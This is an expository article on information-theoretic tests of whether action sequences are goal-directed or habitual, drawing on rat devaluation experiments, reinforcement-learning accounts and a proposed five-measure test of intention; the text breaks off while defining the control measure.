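# Information-theoretic tests of whether action sequences are goal-directed or habitual

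## Habits, goals and the measures the tests use

A person driving home from work by the usual road may be following a plan, choosing the route because they want to get home and know where the roads lead. They may also be acting out of habit, having made the same turns so often that leaving the car park is enough to start the sequence. The route alone doesn't show which, because the turns are the same in both cases. Information-theoretic tests of goal-directedness are methods for distinguishing the two using a longer record of what an agent did and what happened around it. They measure how well past actions and surrounding events predict the next action, in bits, the unit used in the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948. Because the measures need only the record, the agent can be a person, a rat in a maze or a computer program.

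### Working definitions

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) introduces the two kinds of control with the same drive, adding that someone at home has asked the driver to pick up toilet paper. A driver acting on habit takes the usual road and arrives without it. A driver under goal-directed control remembers the errand and uses an internal map of the area to plan a route past the shop. The two drivers behave differently only when what they want from the trip changes.

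A goal-directed action depends on what the agent expects it to bring about and on how much the agent wants that outcome now. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two separate criteria, that the behaviour reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and that the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that a learned cue or repetition produces, regardless of the present value of its outcome. Habits tend to form when people repeat an action within a specific and stable context (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026, *The evaluation of devaluation*). Both definitions are in dispute, and Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, trace much of the dispute to the lack of a positive definition of habit.

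Neither definition mentions the form of the movement. A habitual drive can be skilful and can follow the best available route. Dolan and Dayan describe habit as computationally efficient and goal-directed control as computationally demanding. A single trip can also involve both, as when Kool and colleagues describe a commuter who checks the traffic report out of habit and then uses it to plan. Classifying that whole trip as either habitual or goal-directed would describe it poorly. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis that applies the idea of habit to alcoholism, places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

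### The record

The record is divided into time steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t the agent takes an action Aₜ and the environment produces events Eₜ, and then the agent takes its next action, Aₜ₊₁. For the driver, a step might be one junction, with a left or right turn as the action. Several events can occur in one step (the light is red, the radio reports a jam, it is raining), and Eₜ(i) is the i-th of them. A₁:ₜ means all the actions up to step t, and E₁:ₜ means all the events up to step t.

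*The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) proposes a test on records of this kind and adds the constraint that an action can depend on earlier events and actions but never on later ones. For example, a traffic jam that the driver meets after the turn cannot count as a cue for it.

Engineers who work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, keep almost the same record. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the data as triplets of observation, action and reward. An outside observer usually can't see the reward, and would know the driver's route but not how much the driver valued arriving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "episode" for one complete sequence of interaction. The drive home is an episode with a natural end, and a year of commuting is a record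 of many episodes. Some tasks, such as controlling traffic lights, have no natural end and give one long record.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives an agent's next action from what it has seen and done. Written out, it is a set of probabilities:

P(Aₜ₊₁ = a | A₁:ₜ, E₁:ₜ)

In the most general case every part of the history can matter. A Markov policy is much simpler, because the action depends only on the current state Sₜ:

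P(Aₜ₊₁ = a | Sₜ, A₁:ₜ, E₁:ₜ) = P(Aₜ₊₁ = a | Sₜ)

A driver who chooses each turn based only on the current junction has a Markov policy. Suppose an errand takes the driver through the same roundabout twice, once on the way to the shop and once on the way home, and each pass needs a different exit. If the state is only the car's location, no Markov policy can reliably get both exits right, and the driver has to remember whether the shopping is done. If the state also includes whether the shopping is in the car, the policy is Markov again. Whether a policy is Markov therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the state. Knowing that a policy is Markov also does not establish whether it is habitual, since a driver can arrive at a rule such as "turn left at the church" by planning or by repetition.

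Pandžić and colleagues also assume that events and actions follow a joint probability distribution that is unknown but stationary, meaning the same at every point in the record. The tester needs this because the probabilities are estimated by counting over many steps. If a driver turned left every day in March and right every day in April, the pooled count would give each turn a probability of about one half, which is wrong for both months. Roadworks can cause a change like this, and so can learning. Dolan and Dayan note that behaviour typically starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with long experience, so the assumption fails when a record spans the formation of a habit, which is the change of interest.

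### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, interprets the entropy as expected surprise, the average surprise across values weighted by their probabilities. A value with probability p(x) has a surprise of log₂(1/p(x)) bits, so rarer values are more surprising.

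A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A driver who turns left on nine days in ten and right on the other has an action entropy of only 0.47 bits. This is the average surprise per turn, with each left turn carrying 0.15 bits and each right turn 3.32, weighted by how often each occurs.

Knowing a second variable Y may reduce the uncertainty about X. The uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y), and the reduction is the mutual information:

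I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin C and turns left on heads and right on tails. The action A has an entropy of 1 bit, and an observer who sees the coin knows the action, so the mutual information I(A;C) is 1 bit. If the driver follows the coin on only nine tosses in ten, whichever side comes up, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the observer sees the coin, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the driver ignores the coin, the mutual information is zero.

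Mutual information is symmetric, so the action and the coin give equal information about each other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states this as a result about averages, and a single observation can increase uncertainty about the other variable. If the driver nearly always turns left but picks at random in the rain, learning that it is raining makes the turn harder to predict.

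The mutual information I(A;Y) between an action A and any variable Y cannot exceed the action's entropy, H(A). If a driver has taken the same road every day, H(A) is zero, so I(A;Y) is zero for every Y. The measures therefore need some variation in the actions. When a policy is deterministic, the state S determines the action, so H(A|S) is zero and I(S;A) equals H(A). *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this equality to approximate the mutual information between state and action from a sample of actions alone.

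Tests of habit often use two measures of mutual information. Action memory is I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ), the information that the agent's past actions give about its next one. Environment coupling is the information that events in the environment give about the next action, which is I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ) for the events of the latest step.

### Conditioning on a third variable

Often the tester wants to know what one variable adds when another is already in hand. Conditional mutual information measures this:

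I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose the driver follows the fair coin C exactly, and D is a photograph of how the coin landed. The coin alone gives 1 bit of information about the action A. Once D is known, the coin adds no information, so I(A;C|D) = 0.

Conditioning can also raise the mutual information. Suppose D is now a second fair coin, tossed separately, and the driver turns left if the coins match and right if they differ. Knowing only one coin leaves the turn at fifty-fifty, so I(A;C) = 0. Once D is known, C determines the turn, so I(A;C|D) = 1 bit. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) explains that, in general, redundant information, which both sources provide, lowers the conditional value below the unconditional value, while synergy, which is information the sources provide only together, raises it.

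The chain rule joins the plain and the conditional measure:

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The information that Y and Z give together is what Y gives, plus what Z adds once Y is known. The tester may equally start with Z, and the total stays the same although the shares can change. With the coin and its photograph, the full bit goes to whichever comes first in the sum. Applied to the record, the rule gives

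I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ, Eₜ) = I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ) + I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | A₁:ₜ)

which is action memory plus whatever the latest events add to it. In the other order the sum is environment coupling plus whatever past actions add. Where past actions and present events overlap, a tester who reports one of these sums has made a choice about where to book the overlap.

### What processing cannot add

Under the data-processing inequality, if X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. No calculation on Y, deterministic or random, can add information about X. *Complexity as information in spin-glass Gibbs states and metastates* (2021) notes that this is also called the pipeline inequality, because any information about X must pass through Y to reach Z.

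The proof uses the chain rule to expand the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways. The first expansion is I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), where the second term is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The second expansion is I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the second term cannot be negative. So I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

If the driver sees the coin through a fogged window and misreads it one time in ten, the reading contains 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If the driver then acts against the reading one time in ten, the action and the coin disagree 18% of the time, and the action contains 0.32 bits of information about the coin.

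The inequality also applies to how the tester groups the data. Sorting traffic into "busy" and "clear" instead of counting cars cannot raise the plain mutual information between traffic and the next turn. Conditional mutual information, however, can rise when the tester coarsens the variable after the bar. If the tester blurs the photograph of the coin until it shows nothing, I(A;C|D) rises from 0 to 1 bit, though the driver has not changed.

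The inequality also limits how much past actions can reveal about the next action of an agent with a Markov policy. Given the state, past actions provide no further information about the next one, so I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | Sₜ) = 0, and action memory can be no larger than I(Aₜ₊₁; Sₜ). Action memory can still be greater than zero. Suppose the driver chooses each turn using only the car's current location. A left turn leads to the ring road, where the driver always goes right, and a right turn leads to the bridge, where the driver always goes left. If the driver takes the two roads equally often, the first turn gives one bit of information about the second.

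### From a record to a score

A test built on these quantities could give a graded score of how planned and how habitual a stretch of behaviour looks. The score would be based on behaviour alone, without a brain scan, source code or the agent's account of what it was trying to do. Producing the score takes several steps, each of which relies on the ones before it.

1. Decide what counts as a habit. The decision affects, for instance, a drive that runs as an action routine, a learned sequence that, once started, runs to its end without a check on cues or outcomes at each step.
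2. Choose the actions, the events and the length of a time step, then compute the measures. Besides action memory and environment coupling, the tester wants to know whether prediction rests on single events or only on several taken together.
3. Rule out false signals. A one-way system can make one turn follow another without any contribution from the driver.
4. Estimate the measures from the data there are. A year of commuting gives some 230 drives home, while ten junctions with two exits each already allow 1,024 routes.
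5. Read the scores, with an eye to the habits that could produce a planner's numbers and the plans that could produce a creature of habit's.
6. Change the goal and see whether the actions change with it. For the driver, a request for toilet paper would do. This step takes someone who can intervene, because a record of ordinary days may contain no errand.

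## Choosing what counts as a habit

Testing whether a score separates plans from habits requires behaviour that another method has already classified. Nobody has such a method ready for the drive home, but psychologists have had one for rats pressing levers since 1981 and still treat it as the standard. They agree much less about what a habit consists of, and their accounts differ on how the next action should depend on past actions, cues and what the agent wants.

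### Changing what the outcome is worth

The standard method is outcome devaluation, which makes an outcome less wanted and checks whether the agent does less of the action that produces it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food without requiring a press. One food was sugar pellets and the other was grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one of the foods with illness until the rats refused to eat it. This was the lever food for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. When the lever was returned, the experimental rats pressed it less than the controls did. This happened in two experiments, one that gave the two foods on separate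 days and one that alternated them within each session.

The control group was needed because illness alone might make a rat press less. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must come from which food the lever had produced. The final test also provided no food, a procedure psychologists call extinction. If pellets had still dropped after each press, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something disgusting. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings sugar and that sugar is now bad.

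Christopher Adams then varied how much rats practised pressing a lever. In his 1982 experiment, which Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell describe in *Action Slips in Food Choices*, devaluation reduced pressing after moderate training but made no significant difference after extensive training. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

An action can also lose its point because it no longer brings the outcome about. Experimenters who arrange this are using contingency degradation. A common measure of contingency is

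ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | no A)

the probability of outcome O when the agent acts, minus its probability when the agent doesn't. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in one out of every ten seconds in which it presses, and never otherwise, so that ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter now adds free pellets at the same rate during the seconds without a press, and ΔP drops to zero. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing makes no difference. A goal-directed rat should slow down and a habitual one should carry on. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, lists harsher versions, in which the lever stops producing food altogether or food arrives only when the rat leaves the lever alone.

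Devaluation and contingency degradation each test one of the two criteria for goal-directed action. In the terms of *Actions and Habits* (2018), devaluation changes the agent's desire, and contingency degradation changes its belief.

### Why counting repetitions is not enough

The rat experiments don't support calling an action a habit once it has been repeated some number of times. Several attempts to show a devaluation effect before 1981 had failed, and Perez and Dickinson point to the use of interval schedules, in which food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. When Dickinson's group compared the two schedules in 1983, with the chance of food per press held equal, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

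Perez and Dickinson explain this by how closely the rate of food follows the rate of pressing. With B for presses per second and Y for pellets per second, the usual forms are

ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

where n is the chance that a press pays, t is the average interval in seconds, and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Take n = 1/16, t = 30 and a = 1. A rat that presses 30 times a minute earns about 1.9 pellets a minute on either schedule. If it doubles its pressing, the ratio schedule doubles its food, while the interval schedule gives it about 3% more. A rat on the interval schedule has little opportunity to learn that its pressing matters.

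Interval schedules also reward pausing, since food is more likely after a longer wait, but this doesn't seem to be what makes rats insensitive to devaluation. Rats that had learned to choose between two levers, each with its own food and interval schedule, stayed sensitive to devaluation even though those schedules rewarded pausing just as much.

Whether a habit forms also seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports on rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on. They were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although rats working without such a signal can form a habit in about 360. Half of the tones had passed without any food. When Bouton's group made every tone bring at least one pellet, rats formed a habit. Bouton proposes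 that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward is certain. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed control after a habit has formed.

In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, devaluation still reduced lever pressing after at least 100 sessions, and the effect was not significantly weaker than after 50. Some rats became more habitual over that time and others less. So knowing that a driver takes the same road 230 times a year is not enough to show whether the drive is a habit.

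### Rival accounts of habit

The oldest account defines a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, reward strengthens the link between a situation and what the animal did in it, and from then on the situation triggers the response. The reward is not part of the link, so making it disgusting does not change the response. Bouton notes that the stimulus can be the experimental box itself, not just a distinct signal like a tone, since a habit weakens when the rat moves to a different box.

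In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan recast the distinction in terms of reinforcement learning. Their goal-directed agent is model-based, meaning that it predicts what its actions will lead to and works out their value at the moment of choice. For a single step, the value of action a in situation s is

V(s,a) = Σ P(o | s,a) U(o)

where U(o) is what outcome o is worth to the agent now. Their habitual agent is model-free. It stores one number for each action in each situation, and after each reward r it moves that number part of the way towards r:

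Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r − Q(s,a))

The learning rate α sets how far Q moves after each press. Suppose every press has delivered one pellet, and a pellet is worth 1 to the rat, so V and Q are both 1. Illness then makes the pellet worthless, so U falls to 0 and V falls with it. Q stays at 1 because the rat wasn't pressing when the pellet lost its value, so nothing has updated Q. In the test without food, r is 0 after every press, so with α = 0.1, Q shrinks to 0.35 over ten presses. Q shrinks in the same way for a control rat, so the experimenter sees no effect of devaluation.

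This mapping became so common that many researchers use "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. In older theories and some recent ones, habits form through repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded. The brain evidence also fits the mapping poorly. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on circuits that experimenters can separate quite cleanly, whereas model-free and model-based learning recruit largely overlapping circuits, and the overlap is mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour.

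On the alternative that Miller and colleagues favour, a habit stores no values. The habit system strengthens whatever the agent does in a situation. A simple version gives each action a strength H between 0 and 1:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α (c − H(s,a))

Here c is 1 if the agent took action a this time and 0 if it took another. If a driver turns left out of the car park on nine days in ten, H for the left turn eventually fluctuates around 0.9, whether left is the quick way or the slow way. The rule counts every action, including those the goal-directed system chose. A route the driver planned afresh each day for months can therefore become a habit that copies the plan.

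The same group simulated what happens when such a habit becomes outdated. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until their reward rates swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the agent soon prefers B. The habit part keeps favouring A long after the swap, until the agent has been choosing B consistently for a while.

Collingwood tested value-free models of this kind on data collected for other purposes. In mice, dopamine signals from the tail of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, fitted errors in predicting the animal's own action better than errors in predicting reward. In a human experiment on habits under time pressure, a model in which cue–response links form without reward best described most participants. Collingwood leaves more direct tests to future work. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports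 a result that fits poorly with the stored-value account. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour after devaluation, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour.

Karl Friston and colleagues use beliefs instead of values to distinguish habitual from goal-directed action. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze that has a reward in one of its two arms and a cue at the foot showing which arm. An agent with beliefs about what it can't see visits the cue first and then takes the correct arm, while an agent without them goes straight to an arm and misses the reward half the time. If the reward stays in the same place for long enough, the detour stops being worth the effort. The simulated agent stopped making it at about the eighteenth trial. From then on, a fixed response to the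 starting position produces the same choices as the beliefs did, and the agent can switch to it.

In all of these accounts, habit and planning compete to control each action. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine instead treat a habit as a routine of several actions, which the agent may choose by planning because of where it leads. For example, a driver may plan to go home for dinner and then make ten turns out of habit, without thinking. News that dinner is cancelled could stop the driver from setting out, but the same news halfway home might change nothing until the routine had finished.

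An animal can repeat a sequence of actions without it becoming a routine. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session with sugar water as the reward, they made eight of the rats ill immediately and the other eight after six hours, which is too late to create an aversion. In a test the next day, the rats with the aversion cut down on the second action but performed the first as often as the other rats did. If the rats had fused the two actions into one routine and chosen it for its outcome, both actions should have declined.

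Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska deny that habits are a separate kind of behaviour. In their view, habits are also driven by goals, and practice only makes the pursuit of those goals automatic. If so, an agent that ignores devaluation may be pursuing something the experimenter didn't devalue. As an example, Wood and colleagues describe a task with pictures of fruit in which people responded to earn particular fruits and also collected points. In one condition, people failed to avoid fruits that had lost their value, and researchers attributed this to habit. Jan De Houwer and colleagues later changed the value of the points instead, and people's responses changed accordingly, showing that they had been working for points.

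Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal replied to Kruglanski and Szumowska that a familiar setting brings the practised response to mind directly, and that goals affect whether the person acts on it. Slips of action give this reply some support. In experiments by Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell, students learned, for example, to push a joystick left on a blue screen to earn jellybeans and right on a green screen to earn crisps. The experimenters then told them which snack was available and asked them to ignore the colour and push in the direction that earned it. The students made more errors when the colour had been paired with the other direction.

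Such an error is hard to explain by a goal, since it doesn't earn the snack on offer. Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that the colour had briefly revived the old goal, and the experimenters themselves discuss a single-process explanation. Only naming the goal before the test can settle the dispute, because afterwards an observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour.

### Trouble producing habits in people

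For years the evidence that people form habits through repetition alone came from a single experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people for either one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days pressed about as much for it as for the other.

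In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In one, 74 students could avoid an electric shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal when a warning appeared on that side of a screen. Of these students, 36 had 6 training trials and 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. The longer training did not make students more likely to press it. The other attempts used a loud noise, a test of slips of action, and two repeats of Tricomi's task. Tricomi had tested 31 people in all, while de Wit and colleagues had at least 24 in each group, so small samples probably don't explain the failures, at least for an effect as large as the original. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that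 more training might still have worked.

A joint study by four laboratories, published by Eva Pool and colleagues in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that less stressed participants became more habitual with practice, while more stressed ones were habitual from the start. Pool's group and another proposed that most participants' habits had already reached a ceiling after minimal training.

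Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest instead that the devaluation often failed. Participants may not eat enough of a snack to stop wanting it, or may misunderstand the task, and so keep responding for an outcome they still value. The researchers repeated the experiment with money in place of food and again found no effect of training length. In their view, researchers have been counting goal-directed actions as habits.

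Contingency degradation also detected no habit after three days of training in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, even though response times in other tasks suggest that cue–response habits can form in that time. The test probably isn't sensitive enough, though longer training might have changed the result.

The free-operant study mentioned above had more success when it moved training from the laboratory to a game on people's phones. Habits, as measured by the usual devaluation test, grew with training. The more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had practised more and collected more rewards, which is another reason to distrust the number of repetitions as a measure of habit.

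Robert Hardwick and colleagues showed in 2019 that a habit can exist without appearing in ordinary behaviour. Their participants practised linking symbols to finger presses for four days and then learned a changed set of links. They responded correctly when they had enough time, but often made the old response when forced to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a symbol appeared. The researchers concluded that the symbol quickly prepares the old response, and that a goal-directed response replaces it if there is time. Because the experiment changed which response was correct but not the value of the outcome, the result is direct evidence of a cue-driven response, which a devaluation test doesn't provide.

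*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a similar pattern in a session of about an hour. The effect of extra training appeared at response times of roughly half a second to a second and had largely gone by three seconds. The experimenters had to exclude about half of the participants in one version of the task and about 30% in a revised version, so the finding should be treated with some caution.

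These results make the timing of actions important to a tester. If a log lists a driver's turns but not how quickly each followed its cue, the tester can't separate fast responses from considered ones, and the turns as a whole can look goal-directed even when the fast ones are not.

### What a failed devaluation test shows

A program that chooses at random between pressing a lever and doing nothing would fail the devaluation test, just as an overtrained rat does, because devaluing the food has no effect on its behaviour. But no cue triggers its presses, and repetition hasn't strengthened them. Failing the test shows only that the program isn't working for the food. Calling its behaviour a habit would require separate evidence that a cue or past repetition produces the action.

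Even the conclusion that an agent isn't goal-directed is valid only if the devaluation worked. The agent must have learned which action earns which outcome, and it must now want that outcome less. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained rats to perform two actions in order. Rats that had become ill after drinking sugar water cut down on the first action only once they had tasted the sugar water again. Until then they apparently hadn't learned that they no longer liked it. An observer who tested only the first action, without the extra taste, would have called those rats habitual.

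The size of the drop after devaluation is also a poor measure of how strong a habit is. In Perez and Dickinson's model, goal-directed and habitual control add together to produce the response rate. Suppose one rat presses 20 times a minute, 12 from goal-directed control and 8 from habit, while another presses 8 times a minute from habit alone. Complete devaluation removes the goal-directed presses, so both rats then press 8 times a minute. The first rat is classed as goal-directed because its rate fell by 60%, and the second as habitual because its rate didn't change, even though their habits are equally strong.

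In psychiatry, many studies have found that people with compulsive disorders respond less to devaluation, which researchers often interpret as a sign of overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the better explanation, because practice had so little effect on behavior in their own tasks.

### The two-step task and its imitators

Devaluation requires someone to intervene. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is meant to separate planning from stored values using a person's ordinary choices, so it closely resembles tests based on a record of behavior. On each trial the participant chooses Left or Right. Left leads to room X on 70% of trials and to room Y on the rest. Right usually leads to Y and otherwise to X. Each room offers further options, whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly over time.

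A planner and a simple model-free learner respond differently only after a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses Left, which usually avoids Y, but reaches Y by chance and wins. A planner tends to switch to Right, because Right is more likely to lead back to Y. A model-free learner tends to repeat Left, because the win raised Left's stored value. If the visit to Y ends without a win, the planner tends to stay with Left and the model-free learner tends to switch. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

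Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed by simulation in 2015 that a model-free strategy can produce the planner's pattern. Take a version of the task in which one room is clearly better for many trials and then the rooms swap. An agent can do well with four rules:

- after a win in X, choose Left
- after no win in X, choose Right
- after a win in Y, choose Right
- after no win in Y, choose Left

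A planner that relied on the latest outcome would make the same four choices. The agent with the rules makes them without ever working out where Left and Right lead. It treats the last trial's room and result as a cue, and stores a value for Left and a value for Right for each of the four possible cues. Ordinary model-free learning can supply these values. Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that infers which room is currently better and stores a response for each possibility, with similar results. They also found that small changes to the task can make the usual analysis give misleading results even for a simple model-free learner.

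The imitation works because the agent's state includes more than the experimenter assumed. Model-free learning can't produce the planner's pattern if the state is only "the start of a trial", but it can if the state also includes what happened on the previous trial. A tester with a record of someone's behaviour has the same problem and lacks the experimenter's knowledge of the task, so finding that actions depend on two cues taken together doesn't prove planning.

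An intervention would distinguish the two agents. If the experimenter announced that Left now usually leads to Y, a planner could change its choices at once, while the agent with four rules would have to learn new ones from wins and losses. Miller and colleagues add that planning comes in degrees, so an agent that passed this test might still be using only part of a model of the task.

### What the accounts predict

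A tester can reasonably keep devaluation and contingency degradation as the criteria for goal-directed action, and call an action a habit only when there is also positive evidence that a cue or past repetition produces it. Some behaviour, such as the random program's, will then fall into neither class. The tester also has to say which outcome the test concerns, since the people in the fruit task wanted points but were indifferent to fruit. Accounts of habit differ on what counts as positive evidence, and the table lists the results to expect under each one.

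| Account | Dependence on past actions | Dependence on cues | Dependence on the outcome's present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed, model-based control | Indirect: past actions have changed the situation or taught the agent what leads to what | Cues matter for what they reveal about the situation and the likely outcomes | Direct, and immediate once the agent knows the new value |
| Stimulus–response link | Indirect: reward has strengthened some past responses | Strong: the cue or setting triggers the response | None |
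| Stored values (model-free control) | Indirect: through the rewards that past actions earned | Strong: the agent stores a value for each action in each situation | None until the agent acts and meets the changed outcome |
| Repetition without values | Direct: the more often the agent has acted this way in the situation, the likelier it is to do so again | Strong: each situation has its own habits | None, unless the goal-directed system changes what the agent repeats |
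| Responding without beliefs | Indirect: the agent has learned a fixed response from its own earlier behaviour | Strong for cues now present; no detours to gather information | None |
| Action routine | Strong inside the routine, where each step follows from the one before | Mainly at the start | Possible when choosing whether to start; none once the routine is running |
| Habit as goal-driven | Practice has tied the action to a goal | Cues bring the goal to mind | Present, but for the goal the agent is actually pursuing |

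## The test proposed by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts

An observer usually can't see how much an agent values an outcome, so Pandžić and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use this information. Their paper, published at the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026, defines five measures on actions and events and describes the combination of scores they expect from intentional action. By "intentional" they mean directed towards a goal, so their claims apply to goal-directed action as defined above. But none of the five measures includes the outcome or its value, and only an experiment could show whether high scores correlate with sensitivity to either.

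### Detecting intention without naming a goal

Philosophers usually explain intentional action through the agent's reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "why?" applies to it. Pandžić and colleagues instead ask how the agent acts. They point out that people may recognise each other's intentions by mentally simulating someone like themselves, and that this is unlikely to work for a drone or software.

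They also don't want the observer to have to guess the goal first. A 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues tests whether behaviour looks more like that of an agent pursuing some goal or of a device that maps inputs to outputs. It has experimental support, but it needs assumptions about what the goals might be. The five measures don't need these assumptions, but they also don't identify the goal, so a driver heading home and a driver heading for the shop could get the same scores.

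The result is a matter of degree, which Pandžić and colleagues compare to the way criminal courts distinguish levels of intent.

### Sources in neuroscience and philosophy

Most of the five features come from a 2008 article by Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu explain in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (2017) that Brass and Haggard divided intentional action into what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all, and proposed that the brain handles these partly separately. Zapparoli and colleagues' meta-analysis of 15 brain-imaging studies broadly supported the division. When they turned to a larger database, however, they found that people in the experiments behind the pattern were responding to cues, not following their own intentions.

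In *Dissociating what and when of intentional actions* (2009), Krieghoff, Brass and colleagues ran a typical experiment of this kind. Letters on a screen either specified which of two keys participants should press or left the choice to them, and did the same for the timing of the press. The researchers place human actions on a continuum, with stopping at a red light near the external end and switching on the television to watch the news near the internal end. They say that externally guided actions are generally less complex, a claim that Pandžić and colleagues cite in support of their own account. But Krieghoff and colleagues inferred this from brain activity, not from patterns in behaviour. An earlier study had found that free and cued choices activated similar brain areas, and that free choices activated them more strongly.

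*The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* explains the difference between free and cued choices by competition between responses, without assuming any special internal process. On this view, a choice made without a cue still depends on circumstances, but on many of them instead of one. This gives some support to measuring conflict and complexity, and rather less to treating free choices as coming from within.

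The philosophical source of the test is the idea, associated with Michael Bratman, that an intention commits the agent to a course of action. Pandžić and colleagues take this idea from computer scientists who described intention as commitment towards a goal or a time. They cite Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) for a different point, the distinction between having an intention and acting intentionally. They partly accept what Bratman calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

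Bratman rejects that view, and *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* (Speaks, 2004) includes a video game example among the arguments against it. Someone plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. If the player hits one, they hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View they intended to hit it. They were trying just as hard to hit the other, so they must have intended that too. They would then have intended two things they knew to be incompatible, which seems irrational, although trying for both is a sensible way to play. If Bratman is right, a high score on the test is better evidence that an action was directed at a goal than that the agent had formed an intention to do it.

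### Conflict

The measure of conflict is the entropy of the next action given the events of the current step:

H(Aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ)

It is high when several actions remain likely after the observer has seen what is going on. Pandžić and colleagues expect it to be relatively high for intentional action, on the grounds that an agent with an intention chooses between possible actions, while a reflex involves no choice. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed the link between uncertainty and conflict in 1957.

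When participants in the key-press experiment could choose the key, they pressed the left one 53.4% of the time. A choice with those odds has an entropy of 0.997 bits. When a letter showed which key to press, they rarely made a mistake, so the entropy was close to zero.

High conflict alone is not a sign of intention. An agent that chooses between six actions by throwing a die has a conflict of 2.58 bits, the maximum for six options. Berlyne also saw that competing responses don't always exclude each other, as when a driver brakes and signals at the same time. For now, Pandžić and colleagues deal with this by treating each action as one the agent selects, whether or not it also carries out others.

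### Control

Control is meant to capture how far an agent sticks to its course despite distractions. It is the only one of the five measures that looks at single occasions instead of averages. For one action a and one event e, the local mutual information is

i(a; e) = log₂ [ p(a | e) / p(a) ]

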